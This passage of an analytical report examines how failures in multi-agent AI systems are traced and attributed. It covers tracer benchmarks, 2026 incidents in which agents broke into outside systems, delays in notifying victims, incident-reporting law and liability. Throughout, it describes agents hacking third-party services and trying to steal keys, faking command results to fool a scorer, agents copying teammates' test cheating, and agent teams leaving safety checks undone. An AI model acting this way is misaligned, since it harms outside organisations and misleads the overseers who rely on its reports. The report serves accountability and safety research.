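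The ablations are more convincing because the differences are larger. Without the suspects found by tracing how errors spread, step accuracy fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on the Magentic-One logs and from 50.0% to 13.5% on the others. Without the suspects found by analyzing loops, it fell only to 31.0% on the Magentic-One logs but to 33.3% on the others. Asking a model for suspects without either analysis gave 19.0% and 29.4%, respectively.

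| Tracer | Runs tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompting results, Who&When | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Look-up tracer, TraceElephant, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same with re-running | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| ASCon, TracerTraj | 790 | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon, moved to Who&When | 184 | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| EMFA, Who&When, both parts combined | 184 | 69% | 45% |

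The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, the TraceElephant tracers received the correct answers to the tasks, but EMFA did not. Still, performance on Who&When has clearly improved since 2025, especially at the step level. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may do better. However, newer models do not always improve results. EMFA worked best with GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models that Liao and colleagues tried.

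### Failures with several culprits

Who&When, TraceElephant and TracerTraj each allow only one responsible agent and one responsible step per run, so they could not record a case like the one in which two agents leaked the same password.

Two benchmarks are more flexible. Aegis-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues also used, has more than 9,000 runs, each of which may contain several faulty agents with different kinds of error. ASCon scored 86.5 out of 100 at finding the faulty agents, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly flagged agents. When it also had to match each agent to the right kind of error, it scored only 31.8, still well above the next best method's 17.9.

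The other is MP-Bench, In and colleagues' set of 289 logs. Each expert could mark any number of steps, and the benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. In and colleagues found that when they asked language models several times, the range of answers matched the experts' well. They conclude that models had seemed poor at tracing failures mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

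This is probably part of the explanation. But a model that may give several answers also has more chances to match somebody. EMFA also found many more of the single labels in Who&When than earlier methods did, which suggests that those labels are far from arbitrary. Disagreement between experts is also different from joint causation. When Ash, Birch and Cedar all approve the fake invoice, three experts might all agree that each approval contributed.

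Another option is to give partial credit. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for information in several stages, does this when an answer names an earlier stage that could have led to the planted fault. This seems sensible for incidents, because an investigator sent to the stage before the fault is better off than one sent to a random stage.

#### What the earliest error leaves out

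A decisive error has to be a step in the log, but many causes of failure are not logged steps. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures in which an agent had tried to use a tool. Human reviewers found that in 56 of them, software between the model and the tool had altered or lost the request. The log showed what the model had sent but not what the tool had received. A language model that read the whole log at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model, so at least 51 of those attributions were wrong.

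Tracers can also err in the other direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether AI judges could distinguish agents' mistakes from defects in a programming test, and the weaker judges blamed the test too often. The best judge, which could run the code itself, agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect). This result is encouraging because the disputes over the tests at Irregular were about a similar question, but the judge could inspect the whole test environment, which outsiders could not do at Irregular.

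Omissions are also hard to locate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels customer-service runs by finding the wrong change to a database. If the agent failed because it never made a needed change, there is no wrong change to find, so it labels the point where the agent gave up, which may be long after the agent should have acted.

### Whether the correction would have worked

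Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most tracers never make the correction. EMFA's last stage, for example, asks a model to imagine the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

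ActBench is a collection of runs in which agents encounter malicious instructions. Of the successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9% reached the agent in a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the classified tasks used that route, and it should not be taken as evidence that agents are especially weak against it.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, takes its labels from planted errors rather than experts' judgement. Its builders replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and planted an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the 12,326 cases in which the planted error turned success into failure. The labels are therefore much more trustworthy about what caused each failure. However, every run has one known culprit by construction, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot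 than natural ones.

Re-running can also be unreliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were identical throughout, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the problem.

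That experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and a real model would add its own variation. In an incident, the website the agent visited may also have changed by the time anyone tries to replay the visit.

### When behaviour depends on other agents

Two experiments published in November 2026 show why it may be a mistake to stop tracing a failure at the agent that acted. In both, the same model behaved differently in a group than it did alone.

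#### The spread of cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code aimed at the test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failing. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

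Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

A tracer that reads only the last agent's output would find a clear decisive error, because that agent broke a rule and correcting its code would remove the violation. The tracer would miss the teammate's example and the automatic check that had accepted that example. Comparing the two agents' code might not help either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked this, every cheating agent had written its own code.

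A full log can't show how much the example mattered to a particular agent, but the experiments can put a lower limit on it. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained one. So at least 77 of every 86 agents that cheated after seeing an example, or about 90%, would not have cheated without it. For gpt-5.6-luna, the rates were 44% and 96%, so the minimum is only 54%. For each agent in these groups, the example and the agent's own choice may both be but-for causes of the cheating.

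Some of the cheating began with the operator's wording. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. A report that named only the first agent to cheat would identify the step correctly but omit the sentence that probably prompted it.

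The model matters as well as the group. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the other comparisons, because Vaid did not control the number of cheating neighbours after the first round, and no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The results show that agents can influence one another strongly, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

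#### Work that nobody checked

In the other experiment, the agents' errors were mostly omissions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying under the cost limit.

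One test compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. When both ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The drop was about 35 points for two other Claude models and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points.

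Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers allowed for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

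This supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it. They did not assign the three behaviours at random, so something else could have affected both the behaviours and the result. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to how each run ended, and may have labelled more negligence in runs that ended badly, though it had to support every label with a quotation. The link was much weaker on the news task.

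Changing the team's structure provides better evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Each programmer in a sepsis team may have completed its own part correctly, and any one of them could perhaps have prevented the harm by testing the finished program. An investigator who had to name one decisive error, and who followed the rule of choosing the earliest step, would then pick whichever agent had the first chance to test it. It seems more useful to name the manager's division of the work, or the operator's decision to create a team with nobody in charge of safety.

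### From benchmarks to incidents

None of the benchmarks described here uses agents run by different organisations, withholds one participant's entire log, or includes an agent that tries to mislead the investigator. TraceElephant's outputs-only test comes closest to simulating missing records, but the tracer still had some output from every agent. ActBench includes hostile instructions, though it tests agents' safety rather than failure tracing. Vaid's planted cheater set a bad example and did not try to hide it.

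All three conditions occur in real cases. No single company holds the whole record of Marta's payment. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked command results, and a tracer that treated those results as real could reconstruct events that never happened. The attack also left tens of thousands of messages to read, while the longest Magentic-One logs that Liao and colleagues tested had 130 steps.

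The benchmarks also count a run as a failure only if the agents got the task wrong. If an agent found the right statistics by breaking into a government website, its log would be left out because it succeeded at its task. To use a tracer on such a case, an investigator would have to treat the break-in as the failure and ask which correction would have prevented it. It is unknown how well today's tracers would do at that.

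Causes from before the run are missing too. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that every label in *Who&When Pro* lies inside one completed trace, which excludes records of how the system was configured. At Irregular, a tracer working from the agents' logs could have found the moment Claude Opus 4.7 carried on against a real company, but not the decision that left the internet connection open.

For now, automated tracers seem most useful for producing a shortlist. An investigator with thousands of transcripts could let one suggest where to look first, as METR did with its AI analysts, and then check its suggestions against the original records. A developer who follows a wrong suggestion loses some time, but publishing the tracer's first choice as a finding would be much riskier. Even in the best result on Who&When, the tracer picked the wrong agent in almost a third of cases.

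The scoring makes this worse, because the main accuracy tests require an answer for every run and give no credit for "undecidable". Researchers could use existing data to test whether a tracer recognises undecidable cases, by assigning the agents in a TraceElephant run to several imaginary companies, deleting one company's log, and giving the tracer credit for recognising when the remaining records are no longer enough to identify the agent at fault.

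## What wrong attribution does to accountability and policy

The failure-tracing benchmarks start from a log that someone has already provided. Most organisations affected by the 2026 incidents had no log from the agents and, for weeks or months, didn't know whose agents they were. That delay is the easiest effect of missing attribution to measure, because many of the dates are public.

### How long affected organisations waited

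| Affected organisation | Activity | Answer about whose agents | Wait | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | OpenAI didn't know either |
| Services Australia | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days | OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 |
| DSE wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | OpenAI probably knew for the last 75 |
| RubyGems | 11 May | 11 September | 123 days | Unclear when OpenAI knew |
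| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | None by 10 October | Over four months | Nobody has established the operator |

Uncertainty accounted for almost all of Hugging Face's nine days. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking about its own data as a customer. OpenAI went public a day after its staff made the connection.

The Australian delay was due partly to uncertainty and partly to non-disclosure. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age. The company was therefore unaware of the break-in for at most 55 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. (Accounts date the break-in to either 18 or 19 June because it happened before dawn in Australia.) Bot Mutiny adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did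 not mention the break-in.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to send a detailed account. The email it eventually sent had five paragraphs and said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. That assurance may have been wrong. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that the model had obtained credentials. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI took four extra weeks to send a notice that was neither detailed nor entirely correct, and an early, provisional notice would have served the agency better.

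The email correctly named an OpenAI model, but its subject was a "security vulnerability", and it went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff therefore spent the first working days checking whether the flaw was real, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. It might have got there sooner if the email had been headed "our agent broke into your server".

For the German wiki, the 75 days start from the first visit by addresses that researchers connect with OpenAI. The verb "hid" in the title of Collins (2026), *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, implies intent, which the visits alone can't establish.

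RubyGems is the hardest case to divide. Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told the registry about the attack before their own investigation. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or found it and chose not to contact RubyGems. Alternatively, some employees may have had grounds for suspicion, but the information never reached anyone responsible for notifying outsiders. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams observed misaligned agent activity in late May and did not raise the alarm. Kitts and colleagues also describe agents using Ruby packages to attack OpenAI's internal package store, which could have given the company a lead in its own systems.

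As far as outsiders can tell, Canada is still waiting because of uncertainty. Transluce told the government about the requests on 28 September, four months after the first one. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. OpenAI could have said this if it ran the agents, or if it had only been asked whether it did.

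#### The hundred notices

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Nobody outside the company can calculate how long they waited for notice, because OpenAI has published only anonymised summaries of what its agents did.

The size of the search explains some of the delay. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems filter the records before human investigators review the evidence. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent notices as it found cases, starting with those in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a third party.

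People can easily misread the number of notices OpenAI has sent. OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent hacked the recipient. The reported number also rose, from "dozens" in reports of 26 September to over 100 in Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) on 2 October. The later figure counts notices sent by 26 September, so much of the rise may have come from a more exact count.

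OpenAI's first diagnosis may have slowed the search too. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it initially understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A team looking for break-ins has little reason to search for agents that post thousands of messages on a stranger's wiki. OpenAI now calls this "agent spam" and includes it in the review. It hasn't said that the first diagnosis delayed any notice, so this effect is plausible but unconfirmed.

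### What the missing name changed

Agents had tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that stayed open for more than two months after the flood. Someone discovered it independently, and RubyGems published an advisory on 22 July. RubyGems could remove packages and suspend sign-ups, but it could not switch off the agents, which uploaded another 83 packages in June. If OpenAI had recognised its agents' work in May, it could have stopped them and told RubyGems which flaw they were trying to exploit.

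The documented effect of the delay is that the registry lacked information that the operator's logs probably contained. It is unknown whether earlier notice would have prevented the theft of any user's key.

Once the Australian government knew that OpenAI was involved, the Medicare case quickly led to a task force, a rapid review by government agencies and a forensic investigation. Information Age reported that the case also strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose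 such incidents.

Canada's government had no company to summon. It said it saw no sign of a compromise and began a review. The contrast with Australia suggests that attribution affected the responses, but the Australian agent gained access and the Canadian attempts apparently failed, so the two governments would have reacted differently even if both had known the operator from the start.

The reported number of systems involved also affects policy. Bot Mutiny writes that an OpenAI model "reached" four Australian government systems, while TechSpot says that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the Medicare portal and that the agents' dealings with the other sites involved public information. Both accounts can be true, but a legislator told that an AI hacked four government systems will probably want stricter rules than one told that it hacked one system and read three public websites.

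### Who has to report, and to whom

Legal duties to report could replace some of this goodwill and guesswork. The main duties apply to different parties and cover fewer of the 2026 incidents than one might expect.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, which may be neither the model's developer nor the operator. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

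The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Because Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical force until those dates.

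A separate duty already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, they must report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should ease the fear of liability that McGregor blames for companies' silence, though a lawyer could still learn a lot from what a report contains.

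California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

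#### A case with two developers

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an emergency triage agent from Developer A and a bed-booking agent from Developer B, each running on its developer's own frontier model. The triage agent marks a patient as urgent in a format that the booking agent interprets as routine. The patient waits four hours and dies.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
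| Article 73, once it applies | Reports to the national authority within ten days | Probably no duty, because bed booking is not high-risk | Tells Developer A, then the authority |
| Article 55 | Reports to the AI Office if the model carries systemic risk | The same | No duty |
| SB 53 | Reports within 15 days if this is a critical safety incident | The same | No duty |
| RAISE | Reports within 72 hours on a similar condition | The same | No duty |

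Under Article 73, who files depends on each agent's legal category, regardless of what the agent contributed to the death. Developer A's report will naturally describe the triage agent, and Developer B might never file anything. The authority would then learn about the booking agent only if Developer A or the hospital mentioned it.

SB 53 and RAISE require developers to report incidents but not the operator, which in this case has the only record of both agents. They might well not require anyone to report this incident. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident includes a death caused by "loss of control" of a frontier model, and calling two incompatible formats a loss of control would be a stretch.

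#### What the 2026 cases would have triggered

The Medicare intrusion killed and injured nobody, so it probably falls outside SB 53 as well. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualifies, since agents faked results and tried to fool the program that scored them, but most of the other known cases would not.

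If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Under RAISE's 72-hour limit, it would have been due by 15 August. But those reports would have gone to state officials in California or New York, and none of the four duties requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent broke into.

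A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare break-in during the 55 days when it apparently hadn't noticed it. A duty to search the logs would address that delay better than a shorter deadline would.

Which model an incident is attributed to can determine whether a legal duty applies. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research prototype, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, except testing in real-world conditions. If a report had named only the prototype, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply. Naming GPT-5.6 Sol makes that argument much harder, assuming the model was available in Europe.

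### The criticism that Europe expects a single culprit

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes that only one system contributes to an incident. They want the guidance to recognise harm from interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many small events.

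The Act is more flexible than that. Its definition of a serious incident refers to "an AI system" in the singular, but it includes incidents that the system led to only indirectly. If both of the hospital's agents were high-risk, both providers could have to report the same death. Article 73 doesn't require either provider to wait until someone has assigned blame, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough.

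The critics have a good case about what happens next, because each provider reports on its own system and Article 73 doesn't require the two to reconcile their accounts or exchange logs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one purpose of reporting as establishing "clear accountability for providers". Reporting serves that purpose well when the authority receives one report about one faulty product. If two providers file reports blaming each other's agents, the authority would have to investigate the connection on its own.

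Guidance that recognised multi-agent causes would probably still leave out some of the critics' examples, because they are hard to fit into the Act's list of serious harms. One is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed up petrol prices without any explicit agreement. Another is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading briefly wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices.

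Their proposal for reports from outsiders has much better support. They object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. Outside researchers later found the wiki posts, the link between RubyGems and OpenAI, and the Canadian requests. SB 53 does provide for reports from the public.

It isn't clear whether the guidance has been finalized. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final text to apply from August 2026. Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote that the guidelines would be "legally binding" from that month, but Commission guidelines normally explain a law without binding the courts. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties that the guidelines explain, which gives the Commission time to add a case with two providers.

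### Who pays when several companies contributed

Reporting an incident informs an authority but doesn't compensate anyone. A victim usually has to sue for compensation, and the consequences of naming the wrong company then depend on how the law divides liability.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. If a court finds Ash, Birch and Cedar equally at fault for approving the €30,000 fake invoice, the victim can collect the full €30,000 from any one of them under joint and several liability, but only €10,000 from each under several liability.

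| Situation | Victim recovers, joint and several | Victim recovers, several only |
|---|---|---|
| Victim sues all three | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Victim can identify only Ash | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Victim sues all three, but Cedar is bankrupt | €30,000 | €20,000 |

The second row shows who bears the cost of an incomplete attribution. Under several liability, the victim loses €20,000 by failing to find Birch and Cedar. Under joint liability, Ash has to find them or pay for their mistakes. Ash can probably find them more easily than the victim can, because it knows which companies it shared the approval process with.

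In California, parties at fault are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. Even under joint liability, the victim normally has to show that each defendant was at fault and contributed to the harm, not just that it was part of the chain.

Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement that a plaintiff prove which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. Someone harmed by one of two carelessly operated AI agents might ask a court to do the same, but the court would be harder to persuade if the chain included ten companies and only one had been careless.

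#### The defence that the AI did it

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument isn't a complete defence even when it accurately describes what the AI did.

Under AB 316, a company can still contest liability by arguing that its system didn't cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was more at fault. Developer B could not tell a court that its payment agent acted on its own when it sent Marta's €400 to a stranger, but it could say that the assistant had supplied the wrong account number.

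Anita Srinivasan (not the Srinivasan of the sepsis experiments) argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that laws like AB 316 still assume one identifiable system and a human who authorised it. She writes that when three companies' agents interact, AB 316 "does not specify which company cannot invoke that defense". This seems to misplace the problem. The law's wording bars the defence for every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question, but leaves open how to divide the loss among them.

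Srinivasan's other arguments concern older doctrines, and they are more persuasive:

- The maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defective product that somebody else builds with it. But if an agent picks its own helpers while it runs, it is unclear whether the company behind that agent "assembled" anything.
- An employer is liable for what employees do within their jobs. A court applying this idea to agents would look for whoever authorised the act, and may find that no human chose that combination of agents.
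- Companies that jointly cause harm can share liability, but a victim without a record of what passed between the agents may be unable to show what each contributed.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Srinivasan also proposes that each agent have a verifiable identity that can be traced to a developer, and that legislators choose a rule for dividing liability. The rule could be, for example, joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

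The first two proposals would help Marta, because a handoff log would show who supplied the false account number. But both identify the developer and leave out the operator. Adding the operator would be a small change with a large effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a record that named only the developer would have led to Anthropic and OpenAI, although a government body was running the agents. On the German wiki, the agents' own labels already named a developer but did not identify the operator.

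The presumption is similarly ambiguous. In Marta's chain, the coordinating agent was her assistant. Its "developer" could mean the company that built and sold the assistant or Developer A, which built the model inside it. A statute would have to specify which.

These effects are still mostly predictions. Srinivasan writes that "inevitable harms" will force courts to improvise, but cites no case that a victim lost because there was no handoff log. The victims in the best-known incidents of 2026 eventually learned who was responsible because a company searched its own records or researchers found public traces. A small business that loses €30,000 is unlikely to get either kind of help, so the prediction seems reasonable.

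### One answerable party by default

The simplest remedy would be to make one party answerable to the victim whatever the others did, and the operator is the usual candidate. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* puts the principle well: an agent's choice of action "does not transfer accountability away from the organization that deployed it". Recorded Future sells security products to such organisations, but the principle doesn't depend on those products.

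Such a default gives victims recourse before the technical investigation is finished. It also gives operators a reason to keep good records, since an operator that has already paid will want to prove what its suppliers did. In most of the cases with a known operator, it would have picked a defensible party: OpenAI for Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the UK institute for its own tests, and Bankr for the transfer from Grok's wallet.

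The objection is that whoever pays may not be able to fix the fault. If Anthropic and Meta each paid for the breaches during their tests at Irregular and did nothing more, Irregular would have less reason to change how it names fictional targets, and its next customer could have the same accident. Ortutay reports that Irregular also ran the May tests in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and that Google disclosed those breaches after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

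Anthropic, Google and Meta have lawyers and bargaining power, so they would probably pass the cost on to Irregular through their contracts or take their business elsewhere. A small firm that rents a model on terms it can't negotiate is less likely to be able to do either. Passing the cost on also requires evidence of whose mistake it was, so a default delays the need for accurate attribution without removing it.

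A rule can also make the wrong party answerable. If Marta had run the agent on her own laptop, a strict rule would make her, as its operator, answerable to herself for her own €400. Holding the model's developer answerable instead would avoid that, but it would make the developer of a freely downloadable model responsible for uses it can't see or stop.

A rebuttable default for commercial operators looks like the best of these options. The operator would pay the victim first and could then recover money from anyone it could show was at fault, while a separate investigation would decide what to repair. This only works if the operator can pay. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that three large insurers, Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley, were looking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks from their cover. If an operator had no insurance and few assets, the victim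 would have to look for another company to sue, which would again require proving who else contributed.

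## Records and report formats for chains of agents

Proving which companies contributed to an incident depends on records those companies made before or during it. For Marta's payment, the assistant company, the payment company and the bank would each have kept a log for its own purposes. Matching the logs is much easier if every company also records a few details at each handoff, where one agent passes work to another agent or a tool.

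### What to record at a handoff

The most useful record is an identifier that every company copies into its own log. When Marta asks her assistant to pay the roofer, the assistant's software could create a random number for the task and include it in its message to the payment agent, which would include the same number in its request to the bank. An investigator could then search all three logs for that number instead of comparing amounts and times. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system for recording what agents do on a computer, accepts a shared identifier as proof that two records describe the same request and treats any match without one as weaker.

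Each log should also record which earlier step made the request, because timestamps from different clocks may not match. If the assistant company's clock ran two minutes fast, its log would show the message to the payment agent being sent after the money was transferred. An investigator who knows that the message caused the transfer can still put the two in order. Companies still need synchronised clocks to compare their logs with outside events, such as somebody altering the roofer's page.

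It is particularly hard to reconstruct afterwards whose task an agent was working on. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves this with a simple case. An agent is working for two people, and its log contains two traces, A and B, both of which include calls to Google Drive. The steps taken for the first person could be either of these sets:

- {e : e is in trace A}
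- {e : e is a call to Drive}

If nobody recorded whose task each step served, the log is the same no matter whose task it was. The proof is short because it assumes the log has this property. But many ordinary logs do have it, so the practical advice that software should record each delegation when it happens is sound.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a working multi-agent system that keeps internal records of the run, the task, the event that led to each new event, and who is accountable. The system does not yet record which model was involved, so an investigator could find the accountable owner but not the model.

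### What survives a company boundary

Four technical standards matter most here. W3C Trace Context defines the "traceparent" header, a short line of text sent with a request that identifies the whole task and the calling step. OpenTelemetry is a common format for logs and traces, with newer conventions for models, agents and tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents from different companies communicate without revealing their inner workings.

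*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) discusses these standards because companies want to know which customer's job incurred which AI charges. Investigators face much the same problem, since an identifier is of little use if it is lost when one agent calls another company's agent.

| Record | In Marta's payment | Does it reach the next company? |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier and calling step | One number for the task, one for the assistant's request | Yes, if both companies pass on the header |
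| Model and version | Developer B's model and its exact version | Usually stays in the payment company's log |
| Operator | The payment company | The bank knows its own customer, but not the assistant company |
| Instructions | Marta's request and the assistant's standing prompt | Only the part that the assistant puts in its message |
| Authority | Marta allowed one payment of €400 | Not in the basic header |
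| Information used | A copy of the roofer's page as the assistant saw it | No |
| Tool calls and replies | The transfer request and the bank's answer | Each side sees only its own calls |
| Output | The message containing the account number | Yes |
| Time | When each step happened | Each company uses its own clock |

The header stays intact along the chain only if every company passes it on. If the payment company starts a new trace for each job, the bank's log will contain a valid identifier that leads back only to the payment company.

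*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a standard record of a call may not show what the human wanted, what authority the agent had, or which sources it used. It proposes sending these details along with the trace in "baggage", an existing mechanism for passing labelled data between services. This would help the bank see that Marta had authorised one payment to a roofer. But every company along the route could read the baggage, so sending a reference to the authorisation would be safer than sending the authorisation itself.

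How easily anyone can require these records depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One company can order its own teams to pass on the header, and a payment network could make this a condition of joining. Nobody can require it across the whole internet, where the chain in Marta's case began on a roofer's public web page.

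### Agent identifiers

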